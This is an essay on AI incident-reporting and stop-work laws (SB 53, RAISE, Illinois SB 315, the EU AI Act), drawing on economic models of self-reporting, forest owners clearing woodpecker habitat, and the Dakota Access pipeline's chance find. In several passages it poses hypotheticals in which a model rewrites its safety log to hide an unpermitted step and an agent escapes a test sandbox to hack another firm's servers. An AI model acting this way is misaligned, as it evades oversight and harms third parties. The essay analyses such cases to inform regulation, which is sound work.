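# Whether AI developers can be relied on to report their own dangerous findings and stop work

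## What the reporting duties ask of AI developers

A self-reporting duty requires a firm to tell an authority about something it has found or done. A stop-work duty requires a firm to halt an activity after a finding until someone else allows it to resume. Governments have long placed duties like these on builders, mines, chemical makers, airlines and drug companies. Since 2025, several governments have extended self-reporting duties to the companies that train the most capable AI models, but they have imposed almost no stop-work duties on them.

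The AI rules are too new to show whether firms will comply with such duties when a report costs them money and delays their work, so most of the evidence has to come from other industries. "Developer" means an AI company except in the archaeological cases, where it means a builder of, for example, pipelines or roads.

Regulators depend on self-reports because developers see their own training runs and tests, and outsiders mostly do not. A chemical leak or a faulty pacemaker causes harm that people outside the company can notice. But an AI company may learn during a test that its unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and outsiders would have nothing to notice. California's legislators gave a similar reason when they passed SB 53, the first of the American state laws. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text,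 they found that the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". They called timely incident reports essential for the state to learn of dangerous capabilities as they emerge.

### Five steps, and how each can fail

A duty to report and stop works only if the firm detects the problem, recognises it as reportable, reports it, stops work, and then submits to a check by somebody else, in that order.

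In a hypothetical case, a company is three weeks from releasing a new model. During an ordinary internal programming task, the model rewrites part of the log that the safety team uses to monitor it, which hides a step it had no permission to take.

Reporting can fail at several stages. The company may miss the problem because its safety team reads only one log in a thousand, or because it never set up a check for altered logs, so as to avoid findings it would have to report (strategic ignorance). An engineer may notice the problem but file it as a software bug. Her manager may ask the lawyers, who read the statute and conclude that the risk has not "materially" increased. If the lawyers decide that it has, the company may still send its report after the release, or mention an unexpected logging error and leave out the concealment. Even if the report is prompt and complete, the launch may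 go ahead on schedule because nobody has told the company to wait. The authority can also fail. The official who files the report may have no access to the logs and no colleague who could read them, and may take the company's word that it has fixed the problem.

If each of the five steps held 90% of the time and the failures were independent, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The failures are probably not independent, because the engineer, the lawyers and the manager all face the same release date. The chain may therefore hold more often than 59% when reporting would cost the developer little money, but much less often in the cases that matter, when it would cost a lot.

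### What counts as an incident

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. The trigger for a report, the event that starts the duty, is a "critical safety incident". The act lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
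2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

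The second and fourth clauses depend on the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as damage.

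The first three clauses require harm that has already happened, so only the deception clause can cover a warning sign. A test result showing that a model could help build a weapon is not a critical safety incident, though it is what most people would picture as a dangerous finding. It reaches the state more slowly, through summaries. A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model.

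An earlier version of the bill was broader. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the committee's analysis shortly before passage, lists the concessions made to opponents. These narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The act's whistleblower chapter still uses part of a wider definition, under which tampering with weights counts even if it only damages property. But that chapter governs which employees the law protects and does not add to what the company has to report.

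The narrow version can be defended. People can establish that a death occurred, but whether risk has "materially increased" is a judgement, which the company makes first. A trigger that caught every odd test result might also send a small state office more reports than it could handle. But under the narrow version, the state hears promptly about disasters, which it would probably have heard about anyway, and is much less certain to hear about near misses.

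The New York State Senate copied the four clauses in the same terms into its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as did the Illinois General Assembly in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines these as incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report an incident that leads to a single death even if the model's weights did not leak and nobody lost control of it.

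### Clocks, recipients and fines

The reporting clock is the time a firm has between discovering something and reporting it, together with the rule for when that time starts.

| Law | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report | Maximum fine | Duty to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | None |
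| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
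| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (since August 2026) | None that follows automatically from a report |

All three state laws also set a shorter deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer then has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

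When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. SB 53 does not define "discovering". In the invented example, the company could have discovered the incident when the engineer saw the altered log, or a month later when the lawyers concluded that what she saw met the fourth clause. The committee's own synopsis mistakenly described the 15 days as running from the incident itself. New York's wording, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), is tighter because facts that support a reasonable belief are enough to start the 72 hours. However, it also keeps the developer's own determination as a second starting point, without stating which governs when the two fall on different days. Illinois kept only the reasonable belief, which leaves a company less room to investigate slowly than either of the other two rules.

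In Europe, the specific reporting deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights. It has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm. A company that has not signed must still report "without undue delay", but has no fixed number of days.

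New York scaled back its law before it took effect, as California had. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original penalties as up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment that settled its final form in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. In all three states, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty for failing to report applies only to large ones, which excludes a company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue.

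The reports are short and secret. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. State public-records laws do not apply to these reports. The public will instead get anonymised annual summaries, first due in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Secrecy is defensible because a detailed account of how a model got around its controls could help an attacker, and a company may write more candidly if its rivals cannot read the report.

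### Stopping, and being checked

No state law requires a developer to stop any work after a dangerous finding. The closest requirement is in New York and Illinois, where a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file, naming its owners and contact persons, and has paid its share of the administrative costs. A developer that meets these conditions may continue even if it has just seen its model falsify a safety log.

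SB 53 can indirectly require a developer to stop work. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and breaking the framework exposes it to the same fines as failing to report. If the framework promises a pause when a model crosses some threshold, that promise becomes enforceable. But the company writes the promise and can rewrite it, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The company also has wide discretion over testing. The framework must describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities, but according to the committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standard for the framework's contents, so a developer that promises few tests has few findings to report.

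Europe goes somewhat further. Signatories of the Code commit to deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable before they proceed, though they make that decision themselves. The Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power does not require the company to pause while officials learn enough to use it.

Illinois has added the most to the last of the five steps. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the annual independent audit goes significantly further than the California and New York laws. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Other industries have tested the effects of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors.

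The Illinois act gives auditors no clear mandate to search for incidents that a company did not disclose. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's requirements, but the statute refers to the requirements of "this Section", which covers the framework, the published reports and the quarterly summaries. The duty to report incidents is in the next section. An auditor will presumably look at the company's procedure for identifying incidents, since the framework has to describe one. Oddly, the act requires more of any federal law that might replace it, which must also require independent audits of "critical safety incident reporting".

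New York may follow with *S. 10373* (2026), a State Senate bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in May. The bill would add yearly outside verification and, from 2029, restrict developers to state-accredited verifiers. It would also require the verifier to compare the company's statements to regulators with the verifier's own findings.

### A hard case: an intrusion that injures nobody

Suppose a company tests how well its AI agent can hack, in an environment the company wrongly believes is sealed. The agent gets out, breaks into another company's servers and copies some files before anyone switches it off. Nobody is hurt, and the cleanup costs $200,000. AI companies disclosed broadly similar episodes more than once in 2026.

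Under SB 53, the first and third clauses do not apply because nobody was injured, and the first also requires access to a frontier model's weights, which the agent did not touch. The second clause probably does not apply either, because the definition ties catastrophic risk to 50 casualties or $1 billion, and it is hard to see how a $200,000 cleanup amounts to such a risk materialising. The argument for applying it is that the victim did suffer harm, and an unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic.

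Whether the remaining clause, the fourth, applies depends on details that only the developer knows. If the agent only used access that had been left open, it deceived no one and the clause does not apply. If it disguised its traffic so that the company's monitors would miss it, the clause might apply. The company could answer that this was an evaluation designed to elicit hacking. A regulator could reply that hacking a practice target and deceiving the developer are different behaviours, and that the test was designed for the first. For the clause to apply, someone would also have to decide that the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

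California law probably requires no incident report unless the agent deceived its developer. The same will be true in New York and Illinois when their laws take effect, since the clauses are the same. The episode might appear in a quarterly summary if the developer treats it as part of an assessment of internal use. Any of the three states would accept a voluntary report.

In Europe, a company that has signed the Code would probably have to report the breach within five days if it counts as serious. The case for a duty to report is weaker for a company that has not signed, because the Act's own definition has no category for cybersecurity breaches. A regulator would have to argue that the breach seriously harmed property, or that it violated data-protection law if the files held personal data. The Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, so whether they cover an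 agent still in testing is more open to dispute.

### Counting what nobody reported

Whether companies obey these duties is hard to measure, because the authority has no record of the findings they don't report. Under-reporting is the share of reportable findings that companies never report, or report late or incompletely. The number of reports may rise because there are more accidents or because companies are reporting more honestly.

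The usual way to estimate how many incidents go unreported is to compare companies' reports with a count that does not depend on them. Suppose companies report 12 incidents in a year, and victims and journalists independently find 8, including 4 that the companies reported. Half of the independently found incidents had been reported, which suggests a reporting rate of about 50% and a true total near 24, including 8 that neither source found. This estimate is reliable only if an incident's chance of being discovered by outsiders is unrelated to the company's willingness to report it. The two are usually related, because companies have most reason to report what they expect others to discover, so the 50% is probably too high.

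Even this rough method is hard to apply to AI because there is little outside evidence. A hacked company may notice the intrusion, but when a model misleads its own developer's monitors, there is no outside victim to notice. Such deception is covered by the only clause in the state definitions that can catch a warning before harm occurs. The remaining witnesses are employees. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities. Other employees are covered by California's general whistleblower law, and late amendments removed contractors from SB 53's own protections. Members of the public can also file reports, but the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review them, as it does developers' reports.

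If California's first annual summary lists no incidents, it could mean that none occurred, that none met the definition, or that companies did not report them. The summary alone won't show which. Some older industries also have a separate count from inspectors, patients or instruments, which shows how much firms underreported.

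## When reporting pays and when silence pays

The company in the earlier example, three weeks from release with an altered safety log, has to weigh what it would lose by reporting against what it would lose if it kept quiet and somebody found out. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1990s, with polluters and hit-and-run drivers in mind rather than AI companies. Their model makes it fairly clear when a reporting duty will fail.

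### The basic model

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Kaplow and Shavell model an authority that cannot watch everyone. It examines each firm with probability p and imposes a fine F if the firm has broken the rules, so a violator that keeps quiet pays pF on average. If the authority offers a smaller, certain penalty r to any violator that comes forward, and promises not to examine it, a firm that cares only about its expected costs will report when r is at most pF. Arun Malik published another analysis of self-reporting in 1993, which Kaplow and Shavell describe as independent of their own.

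Letting violators confess for a smaller fine saves money without making violations more attractive. Suppose a district has 1,000 factories, 200 of which break a pollution rule. Inspectors visit a random 10% of the factories at $50,000 a visit, and the fine is $1 million. The 100 visits cost $5 million, and each violator expects to pay $100,000. If the authority now lets violators confess for $100,000 (or a dollar less, so that confessing is the better choice), all 200 confess. Inspectors then need to visit only 10% of the other 800 factories, which costs $4 million. Breaking the rule still costs a factory $100,000, so no factory has a new reason to break it, and the authority learns of all 200 violations instead of about 20.

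The saving depends on the inspectors continuing to visit the silent factories at the old rate. If they treat a low number of reports as good news and stop visiting, p falls and factories have less reason to confess.

Real firms often stay silent, and Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons. The reduction in penalty for confessing may be too small, a firm may underestimate its chance of getting caught, or it may not know that it broke a rule. Some firms also know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. This last reason applies especially to an AI developer whose model has misled only the developer's own monitors.

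### Adding the cost of delay

In the basic model the authority chooses the price of reporting, since that price is a fine. For an AI developer the larger price is probably commercial. A report may lead to questions, a postponed launch and a rival's product reaching customers first. Call the value of that delay D, and suppose the authority charges no fine at all to a firm that reports. The firm then compares two amounts:

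- If it reports, it loses D for certain.
- If it hides the finding, it loses nothing unless somebody finds out, which happens with probability p. It then bears the delay anyway and pays the fine as well, so its expected loss is p(F + D).

It reports only if D ≤ p(F + D), which means that p must be at least D/(F + D).

Suppose, again as an invention, that the delay would cost $200 million. The chance of discovery that makes reporting worthwhile then depends heavily on the fine:

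| Fine for concealment | Smallest chance of discovery at which the firm reports |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 99.5% |
| $10 million | 95.2% |
| $120 million | 62.5% |
| $1.2 billion | 14.3% |

If the fine is $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, the company is better off hiding the finding unless discovery is almost certain. The $10 million maximum in the earlier version of the bill would have made little difference. The last row shows the European maximum, 3% of annual turnover, for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. But regulators rarely impose the maximum for a first offence, and if the company expects to pay a tenth of it, the $120 million row applies.

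Leniency, meaning a reduced penalty or none for a company that reports itself, cannot close a gap of this size, because the calculation already assumes complete leniency. With a 20% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine, the state would have to pay the company about $160 million to make reporting as attractive as silence. States also have little room for leniency under their AI laws, which fine a developer for failing to report an incident but generally not for having one.

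The formula also shows that a duty to stop work can weaken the incentive to report. California requires no pause, so a confidential report there may cost a company little more than some lawyers' time. If that comes to $500,000, a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to justify the report, even with a $1 million fine. If the legislature added an automatic pause that cost the company $200 million and left the fine alone, the chance of discovery would have to be 99.5%. The pause might still be right, since it could prevent the harm. But a legislature that adds one without also raising the fine or the chance of discovery should expect fewer reports.

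The formula assumes that a firm loses the same D whether it reports or gets caught. This may not hold, because discovery may come a year after launch, when the product has already won its customers. If the delay then costs only $50 million and the fine is $1 million, a firm that stays silent loses $51 million even if discovery is certain, compared with $200 million if it reports. A recall could have the opposite effect. If pulling a released model out of customers' systems would cost $600 million, the chance of discovery needed to make reporting pay falls to about 33%.

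### What the formula leaves out

A fine is rarely the worst consequence of a failed cover-up. If a company would lose $1 billion in contracts when customers learned it had hidden a danger, the chance of being caught above which reporting pays would drop from 99.5% to about 17% under a $1 million fine. That is nearly as low as the largest European fine would bring it. Some customers may also prefer a supplier that admits its problems, but the state AI laws keep incident reports out of public view. That secrecy makes reporting easier for a company that fears embarrassment, but it also prevents customers from rewarding a company with a record of candour.

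Civil liability can give a company reason to report a danger or to stay silent about it. Jurors who see evidence that the company knew of a danger and hid it may be enraged and award higher damages. But if the injured person's lawyers obtain a frank report, they can use it to show the jury exactly what the company knew and when.

The formula also treats the company as a single person. In practice a few managers decide, and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch may gain from silence that hurts the shareholders, especially if she expects to have moved on before anyone finds out. Personal liability changes her incentives directly. Kaplow and Shavell cite the US law on hazardous waste sites, under which people can be imprisoned for failing to report a release of hazardous substances. They also show that such a threat can cost the state little, because nobody goes to prison if the penalty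 is frightening enough that every violator reports.

Perhaps the strongest reason to stay silent is that the flaw may never hurt anyone. Outsiders often learn of a hidden danger only after it has caused harm. If a flaw has a 5% chance of hurting anyone, and investigators would trace 80% of such harms back to the company, the chance of discovery is 4%. That is well below the 14.3% needed to make reporting cheaper than silence, even with the $1.2 billion fine. A manager can stay silent without thinking of herself as dishonest, because she can believe that the flaw will never matter, and she will usually be right.

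### Not looking

Everything so far assumes that the company already has a finding. It could also have avoided testing.

Suppose that, in the example of the $200 million delay, a thorough safety test has a 10% chance of finding something reportable, and anything the company hides has a 30% chance of coming out, which would bring both the delay and a fine. With a $1 million fine, hiding a bad result would cost about $60 million on average, so the company would hide it, and the prospect of a bad result would add about $6 million to the expected cost of the test. With a $1.2 billion fine, hiding would cost $420 million on average, so the company would report the result and lose $200 million. The prospect of a bad result would then add $20 million to the expected cost of the test. The larger fine leads the company to report what it finds, but it also more than triples this added cost, which gives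 the company a stronger reason not to test.

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find the same trade-off in a formal model of a firm that investigates the quality of its own product. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also leads the firm to investigate less.

The idea is older than that and began with sellers and buyers. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached the surprising conclusion that a seller will test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary and testing is cheap, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and disliked the result, so sellers do better by testing and publishing. When sellers must by law publish whatever they know, buyers take silence to mean that the seller never tested, and they assume average quality.

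Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, added a cost of testing and asked which rule leaves society better off. In an invented example of their argument, the maker of a power tool earns $100 million if buyers know the tool is safe, $30 million if they know it is dangerous, and $60 million if they assume an average risk. Before testing, the two results are equally likely.

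Under mandatory disclosure, a maker that tests earns $65 million on average, against $60 million if it doesn't, so it will spend up to $5 million on the test. Under voluntary disclosure, it can withhold a bad result. Because silence may then hide a bad result, buyers are warier of any maker that reports nothing, and such a maker might earn $50 million. A maker that tests earns $100 million after a good result and $50 million after a bad one, or $75 million on average. That is $25 million more than it earns without testing, so it will spend up to $25 million on the test. The voluntary rule leads to more testing, but the public doesn't learn of bad results. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better, depending on which effect is larger.

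Their model probably understates the problem for reports that go to an authority. A toolmaker can advertise a good test result, but an AI developer that finds no reportable incident has nothing to send to the California Office of Emergency Services and gets no benefit from the reporting system. The reporting duty therefore discourages looking for incidents without offering a matching reward. Developers do have other reasons to test, because they want products that work and would rather find a dangerous flaw themselves than learn of it from a lawsuit.

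Liability for harm strengthens those reasons, but not always. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then lead to the same outcome, because customers receive compensation either way and don't need the information. This assumes that the firm can pay, but it might not be able to pay for the catastrophes that the AI laws describe.

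The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994 that when companies are liable for their employees' crimes, internal policing can either lower or raise their liability. It deters some offences, but it also uncovers others and leaves a record that prosecutors may find. If the added risk of prosecution outweighs the deterrence, a company lowers its expected liability by watching its staff less. An AI company faces a similar choice about whether to log and review everything its models do, because the logs help it fix problems but also prove that it knew about them.

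### Making the tests compulsory

The law can require firms to run tests as well as report the results. Polinsky and Shavell accept this in principle. They write that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should always make them disclose what they learn.

Their examples show how far actual rules fall short of that. American regulations require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must check fire resistance against a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test for longer or measure how toxic the smoke is. A firm can pass every required test and still not know about a danger that the regulator did not think of.

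Regulators have had a long time to learn how mattresses burn, but the tests worth running on AI models change as the models do, and the developer usually knows before the regulator which new test would reveal the most. Effort is also hard to mandate. One company can spend a week on skilled attempts to draw out a dangerous capability while another spends an afternoon on routine prompts, and both can truthfully say they ran the same test. A compulsory minimum of testing still helps, because a company can no longer claim it had no reason to look, but SB 53 leaves even that minimum largely to the developer's own framework.

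### Forest owners and the woodpecker

Strategic ignorance is hard to observe because a test that nobody ran leaves no record. Researchers can measure something close to it in American forests.

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 in effect requires a landowner to stop work when a protected animal settles on the land, because damaging the animal's habitat becomes illegal. An owner may still cut down a forest that suits the animal if none live there. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, mostly over 70 years old, and feeds in pines of 30 years or more. Setting aside 200 acres for one colony cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber, at mid-1990s prices. An owner can avoid that loss by cutting the pines before they are old enough to attract the woodpecker.

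Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, put this into a formula. The owner clears the land early if

γδ(B − A) > C,

where γ is the chance that the birds arrive, δ the chance that the government then detects them, B the value of the timber if the owner may cut it later, A the smaller income that the land yields under the restrictions, and C the cost of cutting too soon. Suppose that B is $200,000, A is $20,000, C is $15,000 and the birds have a 20% chance of arriving. If the government would detect them 30% of the time, the owner expects to lose $10,800 by waiting and leaves the trees standing. If detection rises to 60%, the expected loss is $21,600 and the owner cuts.

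Better detection (a higher p) therefore makes a company more likely to report a finding it already holds, but it also makes an owner more likely to prevent a finding from arising while that is still possible.

To test the prediction, Lueck and Michael studied 1,199 privately owned plots of pine and mixed forest in North Carolina that the US Forest Service had surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, and adjusted for tree age and species, timber value, site fertility and type of owner. Owners cut 385 of the plots between the surveys. For a stand of 50-year-old trees, the estimated probability of cutting was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles, 44.3% with seven, and 50.9% with 171, the average in the region where the birds were most common.

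A difference of 6.8 percentage points is modest, and the underlying estimate is only about twice its standard error. The count within 5 miles had an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant, possibly because some of the nearest plots already had woodpeckers and their owners could not legally cut. The authors estimate that the extra cutting removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of forest, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. Losing 76 colonies would be serious, since the Sandhills, the birds' main region in the state, had 371 active colonies in 1990. But the estimate is of how many colonies the forest could have held, and nobody knows how many birds would have moved in.

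The study also cannot show whether the Act helped or harmed the woodpecker overall, because the Act stopped some owners from cutting trees where the birds already lived, and Lueck and Michael could not estimate how many. The survey data do not record anyone's motives, so owners near woodpeckers may have differed in some way that the adjustments missed.

Other evidence supports this interpretation. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* found that owners near known or perceived woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear-cut. Some owners were open about it. After the government restricted 1,500 of Ben Cone's 7,200 acres in North Carolina to protect 12 woodpecker colonies, he cleared potential habitat on the land he still controlled and shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40. In 2006, residents of Boiling Spring Lakes in the same state felled mature pines after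 officials told them that mapmakers were looking for habitat to protect, according to *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason.

The forest owners went further than a company that avoids a test, because they removed what an inspector might have found, while an untested AI model stays as dangerous as it was. In both cases, there is an incentive to act before a finding exists and the law begins to apply.

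### Safe Harbor agreements

In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service introduced Safe Harbor agreements in the Sandhills. Owners who sign promise to protect an agreed base population of woodpeckers, and the government promises not to restrict the land further if more birds arrive. In the formula above, the loss from a new colony, B − A, falls to roughly zero. The owner then gains nothing by clearing the land early, however good the government is at finding birds. By 2001 the agency had statewide programmes in South Carolina, Texas and Georgia, and its 2003 recovery plan for the woodpecker made the agreements a central part of its approach to private land.

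The evidence on their effect is thin. In a draft working paper, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting near woodpeckers in a survey of 530 North Carolina forest owners covering 1993 to 1997. They suggest that the softer policy may have removed the motive to cut early, or that the survey recorded too little about the timber to reveal an effect.

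A third possibility is that the survey may have missed the owners most likely to respond to regulation. It covered only owners outside the timber industry, and *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998) had found that, among private owners, only industrial ones responded to the threat of regulation. The survey period also began two years before the first Safe Harbor agreement, and the agency had already drafted guidelines in 1992 that halved the acreage required for each colony. The survey's findings for the 1990s are therefore consistent with Safe Harbor having worked, but they are weak evidence for it.

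A smaller result from the same survey is more informative. Some owners earn money by raking up fallen pine needles and selling them as garden mulch, a business that woodpeckers do not disturb. A woodpecker cost these owners less, so they had less reason to cut early near the birds. They did not cut early, and may even have waited longer than usual.

Landowners near Austin, Texas, could benefit from having their land surveyed for the golden-cheeked warbler, another endangered bird. A clean survey could earn them a "bird letter" from the Fish and Wildlife Service confirming that the land was unsuitable for the planned warbler preserve. Lueck and Michael cite an estimate that a letter could add as much as 25% to the value of a parcel, and hundreds of owners had surveys done. Some owners in the area still destroyed the juniper woods that the warblers need, so the letters did not remove the fear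 that warblers would be found.

An AI regulator could copy the bird letter more easily than the Safe Harbor agreement. The Fish and Wildlife Service lost little by giving up restrictions on additional woodpeckers, because without the agreement the owner might have made sure there were none. A regulator that promised never to delay a model over a newly discovered danger would give up the pause that the discovery should trigger. It could instead make a clean result valuable by letting a model launch only after a thorough test. A company would then gain no time by skipping the test, because it would wait as long as one that had found a problem.

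## Archaeological finds during construction: the Dakota Access pipeline and the rules on chance finds

A chance find is an archaeological object or site that someone discovers unexpectedly during other work. Reporting one may stop the job, which puts a builder in much the same position as the forest owner with a woodpecker. But the find is already in the ground when the digger arrives, and the crew may be the only people who ever see it. A driver who keeps digging for another minute can destroy the find and the evidence that it existed.

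A chance find in North Dakota in October 2016 is unusually well documented because the state regulator brought a case against the builder for reporting it late. The builder was Dakota Access, LLC, a subsidiary of the Texas company Energy Transfer Partners. It was laying a $3.8 billion oil pipeline from North Dakota to Illinois, according to Associated Press' *Dakota Access Handling of Artifacts Dispute to Linger*. The route passed just north of the Standing Rock Sioux Reservation, and police made 761 arrests during pipeline protests in the state between August 2016 and February 2017.

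### What the permit required

The North Dakota Public Service Commission approved the 358 miles of the route that lay in the state in January 2016. The permit included a promise that the company had signed the year before. The commission's *Order to Show Cause and Order Dismissing Complaint Without Prejudice* (2017) sets out its terms. If the company discovered an archaeological site or a grave during construction, it had to keep the site "marked, preserved and protected from further disturbances" until a professional had examined it. It then had to file a report with both the commission and the State Historical Society, and wait until "clearance to proceed is given by the Commission".

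The condition required the permit holder both to report its own discoveries and to stop work, a combination none of the American AI laws requires. It also covered discoveries made after the regulator had granted the permit, the situation that ended badly at Juukan Gorge in Australia.

Under a separate condition, the company could move the pipe within the approved corridor without permission if it first filed a map and certified that the new route avoided protected areas.

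### Ten days in October

At about 1:15 p.m. on 17 October, a monitor from an outside firm noticed four stone cairns while checking the ground for the clearing work. The project's archaeologist came out, helped to fence off the site and had 17 test holes dug. Judging by these, little was buried there, but flint artefacts lay on the surface near the cairns, and the lead archaeologist recommended going around them.

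The company told the State Historic Preservation Office, which is part of the Historical Society, and on 18 October the office approved a detour. The new stretch of pipe was 0.17 miles long, about 100 feet longer than the one it replaced.

On 21 October an inspector from Keitu Engineers, a firm the commission had hired to monitor the construction, saw the fenced-off area. The company's environmental inspector openly explained the find and the detour. Keitu's inspector found no filing about the detour on the commission's website, but noted that it might not have been posted yet. The inspector wrote "None to report" under "Deficiencies".

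The commission learned of the cairns from this inspection report, which it received on 25 October. Its staff asked the company for an explanation the same day, and on 27 October the company sent one with the missing documents and a request for clearance. The company had already finished grading the ground there and moved the grading crews past the site.

| What the permit required | What the company did |
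|---|---|
| Mark and protect the site | Fenced it off on 17 October |
| Have a professional examine it | Completed the examination by 18 October |
| Report to the State Historical Society | Reported by 18 October |
| Report to the commission | Reported on 27 October, after the commission asked |
| Wait for the commission's clearance | Began work on the detour by 21 October, according to the commission's staff |
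| File the detour papers before building | Filed them on 27 October |

The company therefore protected the cairns and told the agency that knew about archaeology, but it told the body that could withhold clearance only after that body had learned about the cairns from someone else.

The preservation office didn't tell the commission either. Paul Picha, the state's chief archaeologist, assumed the company would, according to the Associated Press article *Artifacts found on Dakota Access pipeline route not reported for 10 days*. This mistake is easy to make when a rule names two recipients and doesn't require either to check with the other. The same thing could happen if an AI company showed a worrying test result to a government research institute that has no power over the release, and each assumed the other would inform the regulator.

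### Why the commission was not told

The company said that it had not delayed intentionally and that the find had coincided with its preparations for a site visit by a congressman, an army colonel, tribal leaders and state archaeologists. Its list included Jon Eagle, the Standing Rock tribe's historic preservation officer, who learned of the cairns on 1 November, when reporters called him (Dalrymple and Nowatzki, 2016, *Before protest conflict, pipeline builder found artifacts*).

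The company may instead have stayed silent to avoid awkward publicity, though no document in the case shows that this was the reason. The tribe had repeatedly disputed the state archaeologists' view that the pipeline would not harm cultural sites, and a report to the commission became a public record. The company's letter reached the commission on the day that hundreds of officers evicted protesters from the route and arrested 141 people. News of Native American cairns in the pipeline's path would have been awkward ten days earlier. But the company's staff described the find freely to the commission's own inspector, which people trying to hide something seldom do.

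Waiting for clearance might not have delayed the company much. The company wrote that the monitor had found the cairns early enough that its crews "were not stalled". The commission's staff acknowledged the detour papers one day after receiving them, and clearance might have come as quickly. But the company could not know that in advance, and it was in a hurry. It said it had moved the grading crews past the site because the police needed all crews within a certain distance of a nearby highway by the morning of 26 October.

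On this evidence, an oversight seems to me the more likely explanation, but not by much, because the commission later found more problems of the same kind. *PSC Reaches Settlement Agreement with Dakota Access* (2017), a news release from the North Dakota Public Service Commission, lists three more detours, all outside the approved corridor, for which the company had not given proper notice. Repeated lapses could mean that the people on site never learned the procedure, or that the company didn't take it very seriously.

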